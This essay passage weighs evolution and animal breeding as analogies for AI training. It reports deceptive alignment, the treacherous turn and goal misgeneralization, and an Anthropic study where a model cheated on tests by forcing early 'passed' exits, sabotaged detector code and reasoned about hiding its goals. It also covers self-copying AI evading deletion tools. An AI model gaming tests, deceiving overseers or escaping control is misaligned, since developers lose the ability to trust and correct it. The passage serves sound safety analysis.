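Human evolution shows that selection on an accurate score can produce a generally intelligent system whose goals differ from what the score measures. As a single case, it can't show how often this happens. The goals it produced are still tied to reproduction. Most people want food, sex and children, and there are more than eight billion people. The gap between people's goals and reproduction widened when they gained options their ancestors never had, such as reliable contraception. Contraception of this kind has been common for only a few generations,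 so selection has had little time to respond. There was also no breeder to notice the change and adjust the conditions.

### Bostrom on evolving values

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejects the idea that a developer might hope to evolve good values on purpose because evolution has produced human values once. He warns that in general a search can satisfy the formal criterion without doing what the developer intended. This warning is especially relevant to evolving good values, because the developer would need a rule that gives good values a high score, and writing that rule is most of the problem that evolution was supposed to solve.

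Judging candidates by their behaviour avoids the need to write a selection rule, but it is vulnerable to what Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*. A weak system with unwanted goals may do best by cooperating until it is strong enough to stop. Good behaviour in early generations would then be weak evidence of how later ones will behave. Bostrom also objects on moral grounds that evolving humanlike minds could mean creating and deleting enormous numbers of beings that can suffer.

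The first objection is weaker if people can recognise good values without defining them, as dog breeders selected for friendliness without writing a definition of it. The treacherous turn is harder to answer, but it requires a system that plans ahead and understands its situation.

### When a trained system has goals of its own

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training might produce a system that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans and chooses among them using an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though it results from optimisation, because the designer did the searching for a shape that keeps water in the bottle. They call a trained system that is an optimiser a *mesa-optimiser*,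 and its objective is a learned goal.

When the task is varied, training is more likely to produce a network that searches for good responses. A table of responses to every combination of 20 yes-or-no features needs about a million entries, while a procedure for working out the response might take up very little space. If the network has room for such a procedure and training favours compact solutions, searching may be the easiest way to score well. On a narrow, repetitive task, stored responses may be enough.

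A mesa-optimiser with the wrong goal might still reveal it during testing. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions under which it would have a reason not to:

1. It cares about what happens after the current round of training.
2. It understands that training is selecting it by a score, and could change its goal.
3. It expects this threat to end, for example when the developer releases it.

Under these conditions, a system can protect its goal by scoring well until it can act on that goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. They describe it as a possibility and do not estimate how common it will be. The first condition excludes many possible systems, because a system that cares only about its present answer has no reason to wait. But Ofria's organisms hid their copying speed without meeting any of these conditions, so test results can mislead a developer even when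 a system does not plan.

### Experiments on learned goals

The best-known experiments used gradient-based training rather than selection, but they are relevant to step 4. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. The reward had been correct throughout training. When the coin appeared elsewhere in even a few per cent of the training levels, agents missed it far less often.

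*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and learned to follow the expert. When the agent was paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following the partner and losing points, although it could observe the losses.

Whether these agents had goals is debatable, because "run right" could be a habit. It would be evidence of a goal if an agent found a new route to the same outcome when something blocked the old one. The experiments still show that a system can remain competent in a new situation while heading for the wrong outcome, which is worse than simply failing.

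In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues looked for something broader. They took a pretrained language model and trained it further on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were open to cheating. One trick was to make the test program exit early with a signal that every test had passed.

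The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were only 65% as effective as a baseline model's. When simply asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them in around half of its responses. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

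In the most informative experiment, the training prompt stated that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Rewarding the same behaviour therefore produced different dispositions under different instructions. A plausible explanation is that, in human writing, people who cheat against instructions tend to do other bad things too, and permission breaks this association.

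This is good evidence that a score does not determine what a model learns from earning it. It is weaker evidence about how often the problem arises on its own, since the researchers supplied the tricks and picked vulnerable tasks. It is also somewhat encouraging for developers, because a few words in a prompt prevented most of the damage.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 may have had a goal of scoring well that went beyond the intended task, but one incident isn't enough to tell whether such a goal lasts from one task to the next.

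### The case that training fails

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) draw the most pessimistic conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, paraphrases their argument: even if we know how a mind evolved or was trained, we can predict little about what it will want outside those conditions. Nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that people would like ice cream or sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. An AI far more capable than people would have many more options than it had in training, so any difference between what it was rewarded for and what it wants would have more chances to affect what it does.

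The argument from evolution does not depend on gradient descent being just like it. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue on this dispute, argues that evolution is the only known case of an outer search producing a general intelligence, so people have to use it even if it fits badly.

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* points out that our ancestors had no ice cream, so selection could not act against the desire for it. Unlike evolution, developers can deliberately penalise an unwanted desire once they see it. This only partly answers the concern about unintended goals, because it does not help with a desire that first appears when the system is too capable to correct, or one that the system has reason to conceal.

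### Breeding for friendliness

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that training an AI on a reward does not generally make it care about the reward, and that sufficiently capable systems with a very wide range of motives would score well in training to keep their influence. But he thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for training and prefers animal breeding, because people can shape training deliberately.

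Christiano's thought experiment imagines breeding people for friendliness and *corrigibility*, meaning a willingness to accept correction. He thinks they would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the currently friendly people ran the programme carefully and without interruption, he finds it plausible that it would break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities". The breeders come from the population they are breeding, so they become more capable along with it. The AI equivalent would be to use trusted systems to help test their successors. Christiano also expects AI systems' abilities to rise gradually, with training continuing throughout.

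Dogs offer some evidence that selection can make an animal friendly to people. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* notes that, compared with wolves, dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and respond strongly to human faces, and that unprovoked attacks come mostly from breeds that people selected for aggression. But it also warns that a superintelligent dog might prefer to replace people with ideal owners who would be even more devoted to dogs, since selecting an animal to be good company is not the same as selecting it to want what is good for people.

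The breeder's equation shows which conditions Christiano's argument depends on. Suppose that ability and friendliness each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that candidates pass both on perfectly. The two have a correlation of −0.3, so more able systems tend to be a little less friendly. The developer keeps the top tenth of candidates, which is a selection intensity of 1.75. The developer can also add the result of a friendliness test, with a standard deviation of 2, to the ability score. The table shows the change after one generation, in standard deviations of each measure.

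| Developer selects on | Ability | Real friendliness | Friendliness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability alone | +1.75 | −0.53 | −0.26 |
| Ability plus a test in which a quarter of the variation is real friendliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +1.54 |
| Ability plus a test that measures only how friendly a system looks | +0.78 | −0.23 | +1.57 |

Even a very noisy test is enough to make systems friendlier while they become abler, which favours Christiano. But if the test results stop reflecting real friendliness, friendliness falls and the test results rise by almost exactly as much as before. The developer could not tell the two cases apart from the results. (The −0.3 is an assumption. If ability and friendliness were unrelated, the misleading test would leave friendliness unchanged rather than reduce it.)

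Dog breeders don't face that problem, because dogs don't understand breeding programmes. Breeders also start with an animal whose basic character is well known, but selecting bulldogs for flat faces still gave them trouble breathing. AI systems may vary in more ways than dogs do, including some that nobody is monitoring.

Using each generation to supervise the next also gives serious faults repeated chances to slip through. If every handover carries a 1% chance of letting through a serious fault that nobody later corrects, the chance of at least one such fault in 50 handovers is about 39%. Christiano's careful breeders would need to keep finding old mistakes as well as avoiding new ones.

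### Whether human evolution is relevant at all

Pope (2023) goes further than Christiano, arguing in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow and its good behaviour does not keep up. People who expect one often cite humans, whose culture and technology advanced rapidly after millions of years of slow biological change.

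Pope thinks that this happened for a reason that does not apply to AI. Genes change slightly once a generation, while each brain learns throughout its life. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. In most species, nearly all of that learning is lost at death, but human culture passes some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers do not throw away billions of steps of learning for every step they keep, so they cannot get a similar speedup by preserving what was being lost.

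He makes a similar point about goals. People today learn from birth among sweeteners and contraceptives, rather than training in the ancestral environment and then moving to the modern one. So ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one system before and after release. This is a fair correction, but genes that selection shaped in the ancestral environment still determine what modern brains find rewarding, and that inherited reward system now leads people away from reproduction.

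According to Pope, a developer would have to make three unwise choices to repeat the human case: create an inner learner whose objective ignores human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out nearly all arguments from past cases, because one can almost always find a difference in mechanism. The objection has some force against the claim that evolution provides no evidence, but much less against the claim that the evidence is weak.

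His conditions are also more relevant to artificial evolution than to the gradient training he was defending. A developer who evolves learning rules, and scores each candidate only once after a billion learning steps, would meet the second condition. The developer can still avoid the others by supervising the learning and choosing its objective. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are further from the human case because their language models stay fixed while the code around them evolves.

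Pretraining is another difference. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* observes that current models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution had no existing concept of genetic fitness to draw on. A system can know what honesty means and not care about it, as the sabotage in Anthropic's study suggests, but a trained model still gives a developer concepts to build on that random programs lack.

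### Chess programs and the wish for power

The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that capable AI systems will have goals in the worrying sense. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that the word "goal" covers both the persistent drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to self-preservation, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems, which include no concern for the system itself. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that machine learning selects parameters, designs and training procedures, not whole systems struggling to survive. Drexler adds that developers increasingly build AI from many specialised models that each run briefly for one task, with no lasting entity behind them.

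Chess programs support the view that getting better at achieving an outcome does not, by itself, create a wish for power. People could once beat them, but they now play far better than any human. AlphaZero reached that level by playing millions of games against itself, with the result of each game as its only reward. No chess program has tried to stop anyone from turning it off.

But a chess program can only choose legal moves, and the game doesn't include being switched off. When a system manages a company, its success depends partly on money, access and continued operation. A plan to gain resources or avoid interruption can therefore raise its score, so training might reward such plans. Mathematical research is closer to chess, because the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on what happens to its author. The chess example supports Boudry's argument for closed tasks, but leaves open what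 happens when success depends on the outside world.

Boudry also denies that a language model can really deceive, because once it is in use, its survival does not depend on fooling anyone. He says it can only appear to deceive, though he accepts that this appearance can be worrying. The distinction may matter less for safety than he suggests, because a model's score in training can depend on fooling a grader.

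He allows that selection in the wild might eventually produce real drives, and so his reassurance is mainly about AI whose copying people control.

### Whether intelligence brings values with it

Heylighen gives a different reason for optimism. He rejects the Humean view that intelligence does not determine values, which Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*. He argues that real intelligence cannot work without values, because values determine what is worth considering.

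His argument starts from the fact that no computer could evaluate every possibility. With about 30 legal moves per turn and 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10^88 possible chess games, and a 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible forms. An intelligent system therefore needs a sense of relevance that rules out nearly all the options in advance. Animals got this sense from evolution, and language models get it from human writing, where useful knowledge is mixed with ordinary decency.

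In Bostrom's example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns people into them. Heylighen thinks a language model would never propose this, because it builds a plan from steps that seem plausible in context, and people do not regard each other as raw material. Forcing the model to judge every step only by how many paperclips it produces would remove the filter that made it intelligent, and it would again face too many possibilities to search.

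Chess is a problem for this last claim. A modern chess program has one fixed objective and still avoids examining 10^88 games, because it has learned which positions are promising for that objective. So Heylighen shows that intelligence needs some way of valuing intermediate steps, but not that those values must be humane.

His point about human writing is more persuasive, because it gives a reason to expect certain values from a particular kind of training. But he still goes too far when he puts the probability of the paperclip plan at zero. Anthropic's model had also learned from human writing, yet it sabotaged safety research after learning to cheat at programming. Human writing contains plenty of crime and betrayal, and training can make a model more likely to imitate them.

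The argument also gives little reassurance about minds evolved from random programs, because they would not have learned from any text. Heylighen himself attributes selfishness and the urge to dominate to natural selection, and says that AI lacks them because people select it for usefulness.

### What would settle the disagreement

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree largely about whether developers can measure friendliness well enough to select for it alongside ability. To find out, developers could train a series of increasingly capable systems, select for friendliness with one set of tests, and compare the results with those from a quite different set that played no part in selection. If the two sets still agreed as ability rose, Christiano's breeding analogy would look sound. A widening gap would mean that selection was improving the appearance of friendliness faster than friendliness itself.

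Agreement would be less reassuring if the systems understood both sets of tests. To find out whether tests still work on systems that understand them, researchers need cases where they already know the system's goal. One team could train a system to have an unwanted goal and conceal it, then ask a second team to find the goal. Christiano thinks people can study this kind of deception before it becomes dangerous. If the second team kept succeeding as systems became more capable, that would support his view, particularly if the team could find the goal by examining the network as well as the behaviour. If its success rate fell steadily as capability rose, developers would be warned roughly how capable a system could become before their tests stopped working.

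Boudry and Drexler disagree with Yudkowsky about whether broad competence requires lasting goals. Researchers could test this by giving the same months-long projects to a single persistent agent and to a collection of short-lived models that pass work to each other. If the collection did as well, competence would not require lasting goals. Researchers could also change an agent's instructions halfway through a project and block its usual methods. An agent that found new ways to pursue the old outcome would have a learned goal in the full sense, while one that took up the new task would be closer to Boudry's description.

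Even if lasting goals turned out to be unnecessary, some developers might build persistent agents anyway because customers found them more convenient.

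## Who controls which systems reproduce

Customers who choose persistent agents also help select which systems are copied, because developers make more of what sells. By contrast, in most of the experiments described so far, a single team wrote the fitness function, decided which systems to copy and could stop at any time. An unwanted goal is less dangerous then, because the team can delete the system that has it.

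The breeder and ecosystem scenarios come from *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), a paper by two biologists and an AI researcher in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argue that AI may soon become "evolvable", meaning that its components, learning rules and conditions of use could undergo Darwinian evolution. People control copying in the breeder scenario but not in the ecosystem scenario, where traits that help a system spread become common.

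### Tierra

The standard example of an ecosystem inside a computer is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, each organism was a program with its own code, and copying errors produced variation. The programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray did not write a fitness function, so the programs that copied themselves fastest became the most common.

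Shorter programs spread first, because they took less time to copy. Then parasites appeared, which could reproduce only by using other programs' copying instructions. Suppose half of a program's instructions do the copying. A program that loses them is half as long, so if it can use a neighbour's, it can reproduce about twice as fast. Its advantage shrinks as parasites become common, because fewer neighbours have the copying instructions it needs.

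Programs that resisted the parasites evolved next, along with hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites. Some programs later began to cooperate, and cheats evolved that took advantage of them, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Nobody had rewarded any of these behaviours. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that we should expect selfish behaviour by default when systems multiply, vary and inherit traits in an open environment. In biology, a selfish trait is one that helps its own copies spread at the expense of others, whether or not the organism wants anything.

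Tierra supports that conclusion well, but we can learn little from it about how capable such systems could become. Its parasites were tiny programs in a closed part of one computer's memory, and they never came close to being intelligent.

### Why breeding can still fail

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe, but they do not consider it safe. In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July 2026, they argue that tests of increasingly complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". Biologists use this word for an organism's visible traits and behaviour, as opposed to its genes. A test of behaviour can easily miss a rare disaster.

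Suppose a system does something catastrophic once in a million uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then use it ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million tests without a failure. Selecting against such failures takes even more tests, because every candidate needs about three million. For ten thousand candidates in each of a thousand generations, that comes to about 30 trillion tests.

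The word "inevitably" is too strong for systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, where people can read the code that evolved. It fits better when selection acts on a neural network's parameters, which people can only partly interpret.

Selecting AI systems for intelligence may also make them better at getting round their controls. Cattle breeders do not have this problem, because a cow that gives more milk is no better at opening gates. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the April paper's warning that selection for cognitive ability would close "the very gap that enables human control". He replies that chess programs have become far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

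This answers the fear that intelligence brings a wish to escape, but people can also lose control of a system that has no such wish. They need to understand its work well enough to judge it, which becomes harder as the system surpasses them. Even a perfectly docile system could then pass on faults that its breeders cannot see.

A system may also do serious harm without being very intelligent. The rabies virus changes how mammals behave in ways that help it spread, and the bacteria that first released oxygen made much of the Earth uninhabitable for earlier forms of life. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that robots that evolve could be dangerous even with the intelligence of an animal, because of their physical strength or because they cooperate in large numbers as ants and wasps do. These examples cast some doubt on the idea that a gap in intelligence keeps people in control, since mammals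 are far more intelligent than the rabies virus.

### Whether competition already selects for selfish AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection can act on AI systems before they copy themselves, because competing companies already keep and extend the systems that help them win. He expects this pressure to give AI the drives typical of evolved creatures, such as self-preservation, dominance and accumulating resources.

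Competition could replace cautious AI agents with less cautious ones without anyone intending it. Suppose that companies with 90% of a market use agents that ask permission before important decisions, and the remaining companies use agents that do not. If the second group gains 10% on the first each year, it will have half the market after about 23 years, or after about 23 months if it gains 10% each month. Managers who prefer cautious agents will have to give them up or lose business.

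*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) accepts that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but denies that this makes selfish AI likely. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich consider evolution less Darwinian the more closely intelligent agents direct it, and they see AI development as heavily directed. They compare it to domestication, because people choose AI systems for traits such as docility and obedience, much as farmers choose calm cattle. Even a ruthless market may then favour obedient systems. However, they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could pose a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing without human supervision.

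Much of this disagreement depends on what buyers can see. A company that notices an agent ignoring instructions will probably replace it, so competition should favour obedience there. But if an agent saves money by skipping a safety check that matters once in ten years, it will look better than its rivals for most of that time, and competition will favour it. Similarly, in the case of Muir's hens, breeders could end up with bullies when they chose hens by their individual egg records, even though they had complete control over which ones reproduced.

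### Many breeders, or none

The April paper objects that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify them. The developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may select for whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal for whatever gets past a filter. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that this resembles ecology more than husbandry.

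Boudry answers that many breeders can domesticate something without central control, as thousands of people did with medieval crops and dog breeds. An AI system bred for fraud may do great harm, but that harm comes from the fraudster's intentions, not from blind evolution. Boudry adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that AI everywhere will become selfish in the same way.

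Differences in taste among breeders protect against traits that only some of them want. If half select for long answers and half for short ones, the effects roughly cancel across the population. When every group rewards the same trait, the effects add up. This may happen with flattery, since nearly everyone likes it a little, and Boudry himself remarks that current systems are annoyingly sycophantic.

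Breeding AI is also harder to stop when many groups do it. A single company can end a dangerous project with one decision. If a thousand independent groups each have a 0.1% chance of releasing a system that copies itself, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Boudry is right that selection by many breeders is not yet blind selection, but it makes blind selection more likely to begin.

### Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine is domesticated

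Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that some current methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents improve both their test scores and their ability to write code. Boudry replies that people chose the coding benchmarks, and that success on them largely determines which agents reproduce. None of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

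Boudry is right on the definitions that both sides use. Zhang and colleagues chose the test, wrote the rules for picking parents and could have switched the machine off. But the agent that earned a perfect score by removing the markers shows that people can control which systems are copied without controlling the results, because they can misjudge which systems work well.

They also disagree about deception. The April paper says that models already deceive in ways that make it hard to tell which are safe. Boudry attributes most of this to models continuing the kind of story they are placed in, and points out that companies retrain models that behave badly, so deception lowers a model's chances of being copied. This is true of deception that the company detects, but retraining can also favour deception that escapes detection, just as Ofria's test spared organisms that copied themselves quickly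 only when he wasn't measuring them.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that the origin of deception matters less than what deception lets a system do. A system that can mislead people has some power over them, whether it learned to deceive from human writing or evolved the ability. It might use that power to gain new abilities, including the ability to reproduce.

### How near the danger is

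In the letter that Müller and colleagues were replying to, Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but says that they overstate how close it is. He particularly dislikes their phrase "Wuhan moment". The Royal Flemish Academy (KVAB) uses the phrase in its press release *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026) to mean an event in which AI agents unintentionally endanger the world and nobody can quickly stop them. The academy expects one sooner or later unless people strictly control self-copying.

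Boudry objects that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for an immense time, whereas people have domesticated AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues say he misread the comparison. They accept that the virus had evolved in an ecosystem and that AI may be only at the first steps. They meant that scientists already knew the routes by which animal diseases reach people, and that stricter regulation could have made those routes less dangerous.

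This reply preserves the comparison but weakens part of the case for urgency. A known route can stay unused for a long time, so its existence does not show how soon something will take it. Müller and colleagues also cite an "intuition" they share with Hendrycks that governments should act at once. That is weak evidence about timing, especially when other people who have studied the question disagree.

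Müller and colleagues rely more heavily on the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration, saying the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. The Rio version still requires someone to compare a measure's costs with its benefits. Requiring a person to approve each new copy of an experimental agent would be a small burden and could easily be justified. Banning the publication of model parameters would be a much larger burden and would need better evidence that the danger is close.

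The two sides disagree less in practice than their argument suggests. Boudry supports the safety measures the April paper proposes against self-copying AI, and thinks governments should probably ban such agents outright. He even finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, either by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose.

### From the farm to the wild

For AI to move from a breeder scenario to an ecosystem, it would have to reproduce without help and pass on its differences. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to do this. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains his design, which has a blueprint and three core parts. One part builds whatever a blueprint describes, another copies the blueprint, and the third coordinates the work. The machine may also contain an extra part that does something else. Damage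 to the core usually leaves the machine unable to reproduce, but a change in the blueprint for the extra part passes to the offspring, and selection can then act on it.

Software is easy to reproduce because a computer can copy a file exactly. But exact copies do not differ, so they cannot evolve. Some copies must change, perhaps through new instructions, memories or parameters, and the changes must survive the next copying. People still provide the computers and the continuing supply of electricity that the copies need. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* sets a high standard, arguing that computers cannot evolve into humans' successors unless they replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at replicating.

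Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instruction, though this ability did not evolve. According to The Brighter Side of News, their April paper says that no known agent is capable of full self-replication. This may be compatible with the reported copying, because making one working copy does not show that a system's descendants can maintain themselves for many generations.

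Epidemiologists' reproduction number, R, can also describe escaped systems. Here it is the average number of new copies each system makes before someone deletes it. If R is below 1, the outbreak eventually dies out, after an average of 1/(1 − R) systems, counting the first. That is two systems if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. Suppose one new copy in a thousand has a change that raises its R above 1. The chance that such a copy appears before the outbreak ends is about 0.1% if R starts at 0.5 and a little under 0.9% if it starts at 0.9. Deleting escaped systems quickly therefore limits their spread and gives them fewer chances to evolve.

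If the outbreak grows large, trying to remove it can make the survivors harder to remove. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to antibiotic resistance. Suppose a million copies are running, and 100 of them happen to have a change that hides them from the tool that finds and deletes the others. The tool removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies, leaving about 1,000 of them and all 100 resistant ones. The resistant share has risen from 0.01% to about 9%. If the population grows back to a million in the same proportions and people use the same tool again, about 99% of the survivors will be resistant.

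The same tool is more likely to remove every copy if it is used early, when there are few of them. If the same proportion are resistant on average, it has about a 90% chance of removing all the copies when there are 100, but only about a one in 60,000 chance when there are 10,000.

Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to eradicate, but he expects a long arms race rather than the end of the world. Computer viruses have evaded defences for decades, some by altering their own code, and defenders have kept up well enough to avoid a true catastrophe. Docile AI systems could help hunt down feral ones. He adds that parasites in nature rarely wipe out their hosts. He thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved too quickly for anyone to respond, which he finds very implausible.

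The example of parasites is reassuring only while AI depends on people. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, and software that relies on people to run power stations would probably stop running without them. People would lose this protection if machines could maintain their own hardware. Computer viruses are also an imperfect guide, because human programmers have written most of them and a virus usually cannot devise a new method of attack itself. Boudry's arms race is still plausible if the defenders have AI at least as capable as the systems they are trying to stop.

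AI that escaped after years of selection for helpfulness might be less dangerous at first, because it might keep much of its good behaviour. A commenter on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs descend from tame ones and are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. But if helpfulness did not help the AI spread, nothing would prevent that behaviour from gradually disappearing.

### Proposed controls

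The most direct proposal is to keep AI systems from reproducing without permission. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says in a statement that central human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". The April paper would require a person to approve any deployment in which a system runs copies of itself. It would also treat changes to models as genetic material. Reviewers would check the origin of merged models and of *adapters*, which are small sets of added parameters that change how a model behaves. Routine tests for deception would put systems that mislead people at a disadvantage.

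Absolute control is hard to reconcile with the paper's own description of the problem. If thousands of people already have a model's parameters on their computers, no central authority can approve every copy. Rules can still cover large companies and the data centres that rent out computing power, which would leave fewer places for a system to spread. By the calculation above, even incomplete control would help if it kept R below 1.

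Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators first need a way to recognise when an AI system can evolve. They propose an assessment that looks for five properties:

1. The system can create new copies or instances of itself.
2. Changes to its instructions, memories, code or parameters persist and pass to later versions.
3. It has some way of producing variation, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
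4. Something selects among the versions, such as a benchmark, a market or the need to avoid deletion.
5. It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser, rented computers or robots.

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has the middle three properties. It also partly has the first, because its procedure creates new agents without a person approving each one. The most important safeguard is therefore its lack of free access to the outside world. Many ordinary AI products also have several of the properties, since companies constantly update them and keep the versions that customers prefer. Rana and Singh do not say how many properties a system must have, or to what degree, before the controls should apply, and an inspector would need to know both.

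Some of their other proposals are easier to apply. Developers of powerful agents would keep *lineage records*, which show where each version's instructions, memories and parameters came from. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive provided this kind of record when one of its agents cheated. Before releasing a system, developers would also have to show that it could not obtain rented computers or deploy itself without supervision, that people could revoke each version, and that it would shut down when told to, even in unfamiliar conditions.

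Rana and Singh complain that existing rules concentrate on what a model is for and how capable it is. The European Union's AI Act, for example, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the Act's preamble, that total includes computation for any activity intended to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning. A long selection run that changed the model's parameters would probably count. It is less clear whether a run like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would count, because the model stays fixed and only the code around it evolves.

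Even when a selection run counts toward the legal threshold, it may add very little to the total. Running a model with ten billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per token (a word or part of a word). If each test uses a million tokens, testing 30 candidates in each of 1,000 generations takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. A small model could therefore go through thousands of generations without coming near the threshold, even if it had all five properties on Rana and Singh's list.
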